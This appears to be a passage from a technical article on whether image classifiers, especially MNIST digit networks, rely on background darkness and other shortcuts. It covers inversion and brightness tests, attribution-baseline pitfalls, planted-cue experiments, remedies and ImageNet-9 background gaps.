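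The result also depends on batch normalisation, a step that rescales the inputs to each layer so that they have a fixed mean and spread within each batch of images. In one experiment, the training set contained all the ordinary digits and inverted versions of nine of them. The network correctly labelled 97.7 per cent of inverted images of the tenth digit with batch normalisation, but none without it. The network without batch normalisation may have failed because no inverted image in training had the tenth label, so it could learn that an inverted image never belonged to that class.

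A linear classifier trained on ordinary digits got 0 per cent of inverted ones right, which is worse than guessing. The arithmetic explains why. Such a classifier gives each digit a score s(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of pixel weights and b is a constant. The score for the inverted image is

s(1 − x) = (W + 2b) − s(x)

where W is the sum of the weights. Apart from the constant in brackets, inversion reverses the order of the scores, so the correct digit tends to move from first place to last. This could happen even if the weights formed a good template of each digit's strokes. A very low score on inverted digits is therefore compatible with a rule based entirely on where the ink is.

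### Lighter backgrounds

Lightening an image is a better test of the background because most stroke pixels are already close to white and can't get much lighter. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 changes to the MNIST test images, including "brightness", which lightens the image, "fog", which adds an uneven haze, and "stripe", which inverts a vertical strip down the middle. Mu and Gilmer chose the strength of each change to make networks less accurate while keeping the digits recognisable to people.

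| Network | Ordinary digits | Brightness | Fog | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.2% | 97.3% | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 98.4–98.9% | 10.4–44.6% | 50.1–65.2% | 62.5–80.2% |
| Capsule network | 99.4% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 30.3% |
| ABS, a generative model | 99.0% | 98.1% | 52.1% | 24.4% |

The ordinary network's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on lighter images. A rule based on total brightness would have answered "0", the brightest digit, more often and made many more errors. This is fairly good evidence that an ordinary ten-digit network doesn't need a black background. Moving the digits off centre reduced the same network's accuracy far more, to 56.3 per cent.

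The adversarially trained networks did much worse on lighter images. Adversarial training is meant to make a network more robust by adding training images with small changes designed to cause errors. But Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work showing that one such network had learned to split pixel values at about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This works on ordinary MNIST, where nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1, but if a lighter background crosses the threshold, the network treats it like ink. The lowest score, 10.4 per cent, is about what a network would get by giving every image the same label.

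The capsule network, an alternative to the ordinary convolutional design, was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered digits, but it misclassified four out of five digits when the background was lightened. Sensitivity to the background therefore varies a lot between networks with almost the same test accuracy. It also depends on how the background is changed, since the ABS model performed well under uniform lightening but badly with fog and the stripe.

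Mu and Gilmer also tested whether training on other changes would help. They used 31 changes, including inversion of the whole image, though they didn't report a separate score for inversion. They gave the ordinary network extra training on 30 of the changes and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 91.7 to 96.6 per cent on fog, but fell from 91.5 to 75.4 per cent on the stripe and from 97.3 to 95.0 per cent on brightness. Training on varied images therefore doesn't automatically keep a network accurate on a new background.

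A more recent test found similar losses in different networks. Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, trained several models on clean MNIST digits and tested them on 15 changes adapted from a benchmark for photographs, each at five strengths. The score is the increase in a model's error as a percentage of the increase for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. When the brightness changed, both ResNet-18 and a fully connected network scored 100, so they lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet. On pixelated images, the fully connected network scored 6 and ResNet-18 scored 118.

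Zhang's own method scored 52 on brightness. It feeds the image into a fixed random network, rounds the network's activity to eight levels, and compares the pattern of matching levels with a stored pattern for each digit. Rounding hides small changes in brightness, but it also discards information, and the method mislabelled 11.7 per cent of ordinary digits. These scores compare losses between models, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracies in *MNIST-C*.

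### Photographs and colours behind the digits

Researchers have also put digits on more complicated backgrounds. Castro and colleagues mention 2007 versions of MNIST with random and structured backgrounds. A newer dataset, MNIST-M, combines the digits with patches of colour photographs. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), people find these digits only slightly harder to read, but a convolutional network trained on MNIST labelled 52.25 per cent of them correctly.

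In *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory*, Yan, Heidari and Guo (2025) got almost the same result, 53.1 per cent, with a version of LeNet trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. They also list methods that raise the score to between 80 and 87 per cent using training digits only from MNIST. Most of these methods alter the training images, or the features the network computes from them, to imitate unfamiliar data.

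It's tempting to read 52 per cent as a measure of reliance on black backgrounds, but MNIST-M changes the strokes too. *Learning to adapt class-specific features across domains for semantic segmentation* (2020) gives the formula

I = |B − M|

where M is a pixel of the MNIST digit, B is the matching pixel of the photograph and I is the result, all between 0 and 1. Where M is 0, the photograph stays as it was. Where M is 1, the result is 1 − B, the photograph's colour inverted.

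| Photograph, B | Background in MNIST-M | Stroke in MNIST-M | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8, light stroke |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8, dark stroke |

In MNIST-M, a dark photograph gives a light digit on a dark background, while a bright photograph gives a dark digit on a light one. Where the photograph is mid-grey, the stroke disappears. In colour images, this happens separately in the red, green and blue channels, so a stroke can be visible in one channel and missing in another. A network could fail on MNIST-M because of the busy background, the reversed contrast or the missing pieces of stroke.

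*Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) randomly inverted some of the MNIST training digits, because MNIST digits are always white on black and MNIST-M digits are not always so.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recoloured only the dark pixels of digit images, leaving the strokes unchanged, and found that accuracy on these images fell as training on ordinary digits continued. The thesis concludes that the classifiers overfit to the background colour. Hosseini and colleagues report a similar decline for inverted images. But background colour can't help a network tell ordinary digits apart, so a more likely explanation is that training gradually specialised the filters for light strokes on black.

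### Tests that separate darkness from shape

Background-invariance testing checks whether a network keeps its answer when the scene behind an object changes. Liao and Chen, in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, describe the replacement as

y = m · x + (1 − m) · b

Here x is the original image, b is the new background, and m is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The study used photographs and found four networks with the same average and worst-case accuracy that responded differently to individual backgrounds. It therefore recommends looking at the full pattern of responses instead of a single score.

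This is easier with digits, because plain backgrounds can be ordered from black to white. A researcher could plot the logit against the grey level and see where the classifier's answer changes. The grey pixels along a stroke's edge blend ink with black, so a sharp mask would leave a dark rim around a digit on a light background. Setting every pixel darker than the chosen grey to that grey would avoid this.

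The table below compares two networks that tell 0s from 1s on five tests. One uses only the image's total darkness, with more darkness favouring "1", and the other uses only the strokes.

| Test | What stays fixed | Network that uses darkness | Network that uses strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey images, from black to white | There is no digit in any image | Changes from "1" to "0" as the grey gets lighter | Gives nearly the same logit at every grey level |
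| Lighter background behind a real digit | The position, shape and brightness of the stroke | Labels 1s as "0" once the background is slightly grey | Keeps its answers until the stroke is hard to see |
| Thicker or thinner strokes | The path of the stroke and the black background | Labels thickened 1s as "0" and thinned 0s as "1" | Keeps most of its answers |
| 0s and 1s with equal ink | Total brightness | Gets about half right | Still separates the digits |
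| Inversion | The outline of the digit | Labels nearly every image "0" | May fail if its filters depend on the direction of contrast |

If the network uses total brightness to tell the two digits apart, a slightly lighter background should change how it classifies an average 1. An average 1 has a mean pixel value of 19.4, and the estimated threshold between the two digits is 27. The background covers about 90 per cent of the image, so raising it from 0 to about 9 out of 255, a grey that people would barely notice, would push the mean above the threshold. If the network still classified the digit as a 1 on a background of 50, it could not be using total brightness in this way.

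A failure on a grey background is harder to interpret, especially for Liu and colleagues' small network, which has separate weights for each grey value. In its training images, grey pixels occur mainly along the edges of strokes and hardly ever in large even areas. The network could therefore misclassify a digit on plain grey even if it normally used the strokes.

The plain grey images have the same problem, and can have another at the edge of the frame. Many networks pad the image with zeros before applying their filters, which gives a plain grey image a border that a filter can detect as an edge. A stroke-based network might respond to this border, and more strongly as the grey gets lighter. Repeating the test without the padding, or ignoring the responses near the frame, would help.

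Changing stroke thickness and matching the ink avoid most of these difficulties because the background stays black. The tool from *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* measures a stroke's thickness, then grows or shrinks the stroke according to the ratio of the target thickness to the measured one. It measures brightness as the median value of the stroke's pixels and multiplies the whole image by a suitable factor, which leaves black pixels at 0.

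Castro and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on images of the ten digits with strokes less than 3 pixels thick, then measured how uncertain it was about thicker ones. Its uncertainty was markedly higher for strokes above about 5 pixels, but did not jump suddenly at 3. A network can thus be uncertain about thick strokes because they differ from its training data, whether or not it uses the amount of ink to choose a label, so the test also needs thickened 0s and thinned 1s.

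LeNet-5, a convolutional network, was about 5.4 percentage points less accurate on digits with small local damage than on ordinary ones. Some of the damaged digits had three narrow breaks in the stroke, and others had a swelling at one point. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, lost only about 1.5 points. The damage affected only a few pixels, so a rule based on total ink would have changed few of its answers. LeNet-5's larger drop therefore suggests that it was responding to local details of the stroke.

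Inversion belongs last because a network can fail it whether it relies on darkness or shape. The labels the network gives to inverted digits are still a little informative. For example, if a 0-and-1 network labelled them all "1", that would contradict the simple darkness rule, while if it labelled them all "0", the rule would be one of several possible explanations.

### Why heatmaps can miss the background

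A heatmap colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to the network's answer. Some common methods give every black pixel a contribution of exactly zero, so on MNIST their heatmaps show nearly all of the background as contributing nothing, whether or not the network relies on it.

One of these methods is gradient-times-input. If f(x) is the logit, the contribution of pixel i is

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

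The second factor is the gradient. For a black pixel, xᵢ is 0, so the product is 0 however large the gradient is.

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the image with a reference image x′ that represents missing information. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the real image and averages the gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

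The contributions φᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two logits. If the reference is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, and so is φᵢ. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the two methods give identical results with an all-zero reference if the network's output scales in proportion to its input.

A network with two pixels and no hidden layers is enough to show the problem. Let x₁ be a stroke pixel and x₂ a background pixel, both between 0 and 1, and let the logit be

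f(x) = x₁ − 3x₂

In the image (1, 0), the stroke pixel is white and the background pixel is black. The logit is 1, so the network outputs "1". If the background pixel were white, the logit would be −2 and the output would be "0". The black pixel is essential to the output, but gradient-times-input assigns it −3 × 0 = 0, while the stroke pixel gets 1 × 1 = 1.

The result from integrated gradients depends on the reference image.

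| Reference image | Logit of the reference | Contribution of the stroke pixel | Contribution of the background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| White (1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 3 |

In each row, the two contributions add up to the image's logit, which is 1, minus the reference's logit. All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The black reference is used to measure how much the logit changes when the stroke is lit on a black image, and the white reference how much it changes when the background of a white image is darkened.

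The effect is even more misleading on a whole digit. Suppose a network does not use shape and computes the logit for "1" as f(x) = c − kΣxᵢ, where c and k are positive constants, so less ink gives a higher logit. With gradient-times-input, each pixel contributes −kxᵢ, so the heatmap is a copy of the digit with the sign flipped. A reader might conclude that the network relied on the stroke's shape, when it had only added up the pixels. With a white reference, each pixel would contribute k(1 − xᵢ), and the heatmap would highlight the whole background.

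*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares the problem to a medical network that uses blood sugar. A reading of zero would be fatal, but the method would give it no importance if the reference were also zero. The article shows the same effect in photographs, where a black reference leaves the black parts of a killer whale unmarked. A reference of any other single colour would leave pixels of that colour unmarked.

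The article also considers several alternatives, which would have different effects on MNIST:

- A blurred copy of the image differs from the original mainly near edges. It would give some credit to background pixels beside the stroke but almost none to those further away.
- The most distant possible image makes each dark pixel white and each light pixel black. It would include the whole background, but it would also contain the digit's outline, so it's a poor stand-in for missing information.
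- Random noise gives most black pixels some credit. The result depends on the particular noise, so it makes sense to average over many examples.

Another option is to use real training images as references and average the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) calls this method expected gradients and recommends it because it does not force one particular pixel value to be unimportant. In the two-pixel example, a background pixel's contribution would be 3 times its average value in the training images. That would be 1.5 for a pixel that was white in half of them, but still 0 for a pixel that was always black, as pixels near the edge of an MNIST image usually are.

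SHAP, the method that Lin and Fukuyama studied, has a similar starting point. The contributions it assigns to pixels add up to the difference between the output for one image and the average output for the training set. A black pixel can therefore receive credit if it is often lit in other digits, such as a pixel in the hole of a 0. This helps identify which gaps in a digit matter, but it reveals little about how the network would respond if the whole background became grey.

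Even the way a program stores black can alter the heatmap. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two MNIST networks, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. They adjusted the constants in the first layer so that both networks gave the same outputs for the same digits, with an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. The gradients were identical too, but gradient-times-input produced different heatmaps.

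The two-pixel network shows why. If pixel values run from −1 to 0, the image (1, 0) becomes (0, −1), and the equivalent formula is f(x) = x₁ − 3x₂ − 2. The logit is still 1, but the stroke pixel now contributes 1 × 0 = 0 and the background pixel contributes −3 × −1 = 3. All the credit has moved from the stroke to the background, although the network's behaviour is unchanged.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the reference is the darkest value in the dataset instead of 0. The heatmaps then match, but black pixels get no credit in either. Kindermans and colleagues also added a fixed chequered pattern to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it out. The pattern appeared in the heatmaps from gradient-times-input and from integrated gradients with every reference they tried.

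*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the reference for photographs because it contains no objects and may show edges more clearly than noise does. But the paper advises checking that the network's score for the reference is close to zero. For the small network of Liu and colleagues, static would fail this check because its logit is about −55, and a black image would also fail if its logit is near 18. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero reference "often pathological" because black pixels are themselves features.

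The small network receives each pixel as a list of 256 entries, and a black pixel has a 1 in the first entry, so gradient-times-input can give it credit if the program applies the method to the entries. Integrated gradients with a black reference image would still give it zero, because the image and the reference have the same list at that pixel. One heatmap of a digit could therefore give the background credit while another gives it none. Only changing the pixels and running the network again would show how its answer depends on them.

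## When training offers a background cue, do networks take it?

In ordinary MNIST, the amount of ink varies with the shape of the digit, so it's hard to tell which of the two a network has learned. Researchers can get around this by adding a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in the test images. Unlike inverting a digit, this can leave the strokes exactly as they were in training.

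### One pixel or a texture

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built two versions of a dataset called shiftMNIST. In one, each training image has a single extra pixel near the left border whose position reveals the digit. The test images lack this pixel. In the other, each digit sits on a textured background. Each digit has its own type of texture in the training images, but the textures are random in the test images.

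| Network and training method | Error with pixel | Error without pixel | Error with matching texture | Error with random texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.00% | 73.80% | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 0.00% | 57.09% | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence loss | 0.02% | 34.73% | 0.53% | 59.99% |

Random guessing and answering by texture alone would each give an error of 90 per cent, so the ResNet had learned almost nothing about the digits in front of the textures. The single pixel is the cleaner test, because removing it leaves an ordinary MNIST digit. The same kind of invertible network, trained without the extra pixel, had an error of only 0.39 per cent on such digits.

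Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If one pixel is enough to bring this probability close to 1, the loss is already close to zero, and learning the digit's shape would hardly reduce it.

The remedy of Jacobsen and colleagues, the independence cross-entropy loss, relies on an invertible network, whose output contains all the information needed to recover the input exactly. Ten of the output numbers, z_s, are the scores for the ten digits, and the rest, z_n, don't affect the answer. If the scores depend only on the extra pixel, the information about the digit's shape must be in z_n.

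A second classifier therefore tries to read the digit from z_n, while the main network learns to prevent this. With θ for the weights of the main network and φ for those of the second classifier, the loss is

min over θ, max over φ: E[−log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n)]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second term is high when the second classifier predicts the label y well. The main network can lower this term by moving everything that identifies the digit, including its shape, out of z_n and into the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues also added a term that makes training more stable.

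In the same type of network, this loss reduced the error by about 22 percentage points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. The paper's headline figure of almost 38 per cent comes from a comparison with the ResNet. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the scores keep all the information about the label after the cue disappears. But even then the correct digit may not have the highest score, and more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

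### How reliable does the cue have to be?

The cues in shiftMNIST predicted the digit perfectly during training. In experiments published in June 2026, Park and colleagues varied how reliably a planted texture predicted the digit. Their digit tests put the texture on the strokes, not in the background, so they show how networks respond to an easy visual cue in general. The digits come from a small handwritten set included in the software library scikit-learn.

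Each image has a digit label y and a texture label t. The match probability is

p = P(t = y)

When the texture doesn't match the digit, it comes from one of the other classes at random. With ten classes, p = 0.10 makes the texture useless as a cue, and p = 1 makes it perfect. The information that the texture gives about the digit, in bits, is

I = log₂ 10 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/9)

Conflict accuracy is the share of correct answers on images whose texture belongs to a different class from the digit. The texture-choice rate is the share of these images that the classifier labels according to the texture. Unlike the error rates in shiftMNIST, the texture-choice rate distinguishes a classifier that follows the cue from one that makes other errors.

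Park and colleagues took ten fixed ways of representing an image as numbers: the raw pixels, two networks with random weights, and seven networks that other researchers had trained. They trained only a linear classifier on each one.

| Match probability p | Information (bits) | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
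| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

Matched accuracy is measured on test images that were meant to have the same link between texture and digit as the training images. The texture must have matched the digit more often than intended, because at p = 0.50 an even mix of matching and conflicting images could give an accuracy of at most about 0.75, but the accuracy in the table is 0.861. The rise in this column therefore partly reflects growing use of the texture.

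Most of the drop in conflict accuracy came above p = 0.75. At p = 0.75, when the texture indicated the right digit three times out of four, conflict accuracy had already fallen noticeably, but the classifiers still followed the digit more often than the texture. Blurring or otherwise degrading the training images didn't help when the texture was a perfect cue, since conflict accuracy was only 0.038.

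The representations never changed in this experiment, so it shows how easily a classifier can learn a shortcut from existing features. Park and colleagues also trained two small networks from start to finish. They first trained each network with textures of a chosen reliability, then fine-tuned it on images in which texture strongly predicted the digit.

After one pass through the fine-tuning images, the convolutional network's conflict accuracy was 0.633 if early training had used p = 0.25, and 0.032 if it had used p = 1. The other network used attention, which combines information from different patches of the image. Its conflict accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.480, so it also relied on the cue, but less heavily.

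Park and colleagues laid textures over photographs of objects from CIFAR-10 and found that early training with an unreliable texture gave no lasting protection against relying on it. Two convolutional networks trained at p = 0.10 averaged a conflict accuracy of 0.305. One pass of fine-tuning with a reliable texture reduced it to 0.047, and after 48 passes it was zero and every answer followed the texture.

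Accuracy on matched images would not have revealed the problem. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, two classifiers built on the same pretrained network scored 0.894 and 0.891 on matched images, but 0.725 and 0.037 on conflict images.

### Why the easy cue wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that each joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label.

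All four large convolutional networks in the study used only the digit. Swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the answers, while swapping the digits made the answers useless. The photographs were also learnable, since one network reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They tested a simple cue that allowed only 95 per cent accuracy alongside more complex cues that allowed 100 per cent. Small fully connected networks relied entirely on the simple cue and got about 95 per cent of the test examples right. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and made no errors.

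One threshold on total brightness separates most 0s from most 1s, so brightness looks like a cue of this kind. But one threshold on a single central pixel separates them even better, so being separable by one threshold doesn't explain why a network would prefer brightness to the position of the ink.

Part of the explanation may be how strongly each cue affects the early steps of training. Suppose a network computes the logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. For an example whose correct answer is "1", each training step changes the weights by

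Δwᵢ = η(1 − P)xᵢ

where P is the network's current probability for "1" and η is a small constant. If x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 1, the first weight grows four times as fast as the second. It also multiplies a number four times as large, so the first cue contributes 16 times as much to the logit. Once P reaches 0.95, the steps are only a tenth of their original size, and the second cue has little chance to catch up.

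Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's "predictivity", or how reliably it indicates the label, from its "availability", or how easily a network can extract it. They made images containing a circle and a square of varying sizes, whose colours both helped to predict the label. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour than the best possible classifier would, even in some cases where that colour was the less reliable cue.

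In experiments with simple lists of numbers, this bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear networks, whose output is just a weighted sum of the inputs. For a very wide two-layer network that replaces negative sums with 0, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The first cue has more influence than the second when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here a is the cue's availability, and μ is the distance from each class average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. Total brightness has an estimated accuracy of 92 per cent on 0s and 1s, which corresponds to a μ of 1.4. The best single pixel has an accuracy of 99 per cent, which corresponds to a μ of 2.3. By this rule, brightness would have more influence than that pixel if it were at least 1.7 times as available.

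That is plausible because brightness is spread over the whole image. It's even more plausible for the small network of Liu and colleagues, since average pooling discards where the ink is but keeps how much there is. However, the rule doesn't cover convolutional networks, and it gives only the direction of the preference, not its strength.

Studies also disagree somewhat about how completely networks ignore the harder cue. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the joined digits and photographs learn to respond to the photographs, and that this can be seen when only the highest-ranking components of the network remain. If so, a network can learn a cue that has almost no effect on its answers.

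### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Planted backgrounds also let researchers check whether a network itself changes when its heatmaps improve. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed clothes from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset in the same format as MNIST, on photographs from CIFAR-10. The type of photograph matched the type of garment in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. Other versions had a coloured square in the corner or a colour tint over the whole image.

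To find out what a network was using, they tested it on two kinds of altered image. Foreground-only images show the garment on a plain background of average colour. Shortcut-only images keep the planted cue and cover the garment. The difference between the two accuracies,

Φ = A_foreground − A_shortcut

is positive when the network does better with the garment than with the cue.

ResNet-18 relied mostly on the garment when the photographic background was a weak cue, and increasingly on the background when the match rate reached 95 per cent. When the cue was a coloured square, it relied more on the square than on the garment at all three rates. Equally reliable cues can therefore have very different effects, as the idea of availability would suggest.

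Dembinsky and colleagues then tried explanation-guided learning, which uses an outline of the object to influence training. Two of their methods act on the heatmap. One penalises any importance outside the garment, and the other rewards a heatmap that matches the garment's outline. These methods increased the share of the heatmap inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with random cues rose by at most 1.6 points.

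A more direct method adds foreground-only copies of the images to the training data. It improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the garment, although the heatmaps improved less. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the paper describes choosing each method's strength by its accuracy on the images with random cues.

Better-looking heatmaps did not reliably go with better behaviour. With 95 per cent matching backgrounds, training on foreground-only copies made ResNet-18 more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six types of heatmap became worse at identifying the pixels that affected its answers.

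### Do several networks disagree when there is a shortcut?

If several rules fit the training data, networks with different starting weights might learn different ones. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, looked for such disagreement in groups of three small convolutional networks. The networks sorted MNIST digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In some of the training sets, the first class was red, the second green and the third blue.

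The researchers measured disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of their combined prediction:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which is 0 when a prediction gives one class all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose three networks choose among three classes. If each network is certain of a different class, their average prediction is one third for each class and the disagreement is as high as possible. If each network gives every class a probability of one third, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

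They then tested the networks on 0s, which none of them had seen. Even in the least confident fifth of predictions, networks trained on fully coloured images were often completely confident and completely disagreed with each other, while those trained on ordinary images varied widely in both confidence and disagreement.

Training on coloured images also reduced accuracy on ordinary, uncoloured digits from the three classes. Accuracy was 97 per cent when none of the training images were coloured and 95 per cent when half were. It fell to 67 per cent when 95 per cent of the images were coloured, and to 41 per cent when all of them were. Guessing would give 33 per cent. When half the images were coloured, the uncoloured half was apparently enough for the networks to learn shape.

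A single coloured pixel had a weaker and less consistent effect. When every training image had one, the networks began to agree again late in training. Wimmer and colleagues point out that all the networks in a group can learn the same shortcut, which leaves no disagreement to detect. For example, ten networks that all used background darkness to tell 0 from 1 would look consistent.

### Remedies and what they cost

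The planted cue closest to background darkness is stroke thickness. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using the thinned and thickened digits of Castro and colleagues. In 95 per cent of the training images, the low digits were thin and the high digits thick. In one test set, 95 per cent of the images had the reverse pairing, with thick low digits and thin high digits.

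Their score is the percentage chance that the network ranks a random high digit above a random low one. A network that used only thickness would score about 5 on the reversed test. With ordinary training, the network scored 88 on that test, compared with 96 on the standard test images, so it relied partly on thickness but mainly on the digits. It also had to label thickness as a second task, which may have made it easier to distinguish thickness from the digits.

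Rebalancing, which means showing the rare combinations more often during training, raised the score to 97. Müller and Berens got 98 by also penalising statistical dependence between the features for digit and thickness. When thickness matched the digit group in 85 per cent of the images or fewer, no remedy helped substantially. When it matched in 98 per cent, the best remedies added 25 to 30 points.

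Rebalancing requires someone to know what the cue is and which images contain it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting a trained network when data are limited and few images break the link between cue and label. It found that this requirement is a common obstacle, since four of the methods need a label for the cue as well as the class. Having so few images that break the link also made it hard to choose good settings.

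Without such labels, a program can group images by their heatmaps. In Delzer and Bender's example, a network is trained on MNIST with half of the 0s coloured red. The heatmaps of the 0s form two clusters because the network recognises the red ones by colour and the white ones by shape. This grouping would probably miss a rule based on background darkness, since several common types of heatmap leave black pixels blank.

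*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) describes a test of methods for reducing a network's reliance on a background cue, in this case a bright marker in the black corner of MNIST images. The methods penalise features that behave differently in different groups of training images. At high strengths, some of these penalties also removed information about the digit, while a milder one left much of the marker's influence in place.

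| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Cue labels and some exceptions | Repeats the same few exceptions |
| Separating digit and cue features | Cue labels | Did less than rebalancing in some versions |
| Training on foreground-only copies | An outline of each object | Works poorly when the cue covers the object too |
| Penalising the heatmap | An outline of each object | Improves the heatmap more than the behaviour |
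| Adding edited images that change the network's answer | A program that makes realistic edits | More complex, but the most consistent in the tests of Delzer and Bender |
| Independence loss | An invertible network | More than a third of answers still wrong after the cue was gone |
| Penalising differences between groups of images | Several groups with different cue patterns | Can erase information about the digit |

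Shah and colleagues found that combining several independently trained networks did not stop them from relying on the simplest cue. Adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust but did not make them use the complex cues.

### What planted cues can prove about ordinary MNIST

These experiments show that a network can reach almost perfect accuracy by using a background cue, even when the digit itself is easy to read. High accuracy on ordinary MNIST therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. But nobody planted a cue in MNIST, and background darkness differs in several ways from the cues planted in these experiments.

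Darkness is a less reliable cue. For 0s and 1s, its estimated accuracy of 92 per cent is within the range where stroke thickness began to matter in Müller and Berens's study. For all ten digits, it is so weak that a large shortcut of this kind is unlikely. The comparison is rough even for 0s and 1s, because their shapes are easier to tell apart than those of low and high digits, so a network has less to gain from a shortcut.

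Background darkness is also harder to separate from the digit than a planted cue is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because their features are easier to define. A researcher can delete a planted pixel without changing the digit, but removing the dark background of an MNIST digit means changing the ink or the brightness around it. Training on foreground-only copies would change nothing, since an MNIST digit on a plain black background is the original image.

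Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network on ordinary MNIST, without any planted cue. They then trained a second classifier on only those output numbers that had no effect on the network's answers. The second classifier had an error of 0.34 per cent, slightly better than the network's 0.39 per cent.

They could also combine the scores from one digit with the unused numbers from another and run the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second digit but had exactly the same scores as the first. So the numbers that ordinary training left unused held enough information to identify almost every digit. The scores could have depended on the amount of ink, a few pieces of stroke, or something else that people couldn't see in the altered images.

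## Do classifiers of photographs rely on the background too?

Photographs naturally contain background cues. Fish are usually in water and polar bears are usually on snow, so a network can learn to recognize the animal by the water or snow. Researchers can cut an animal out of a photograph and put it on a different background, which makes background use easier to measure than it is with MNIST digits.

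### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues designed the best-known test of this kind in *Noise or Signal* (2020), which Liu and colleagues cited when they suggested that their digit network relied on the background. The test uses photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes of objects. Xiao and colleagues grouped some of these classes into nine broader ones, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. They made several versions of each photograph.

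| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Background only | Covered by a black rectangle or by repeated strips of the background | Unchanged |
| Object only | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-same | Cut out and pasted | From a photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-random | Cut out and pasted | From a photograph of a random class |

Networks trained only on backgrounds got about 40 to 50 per cent of the original photographs right, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class. A little of this information comes from the size of the covered area, since a network trained only on objects against black got about 23 per cent of the background-only images right.

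That a network can learn from backgrounds doesn't mean that it normally depends on them. To measure dependence, Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on mixed-same − accuracy on mixed-random

The table shows the results for two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. One was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones.

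| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-random | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only (repeated strips) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

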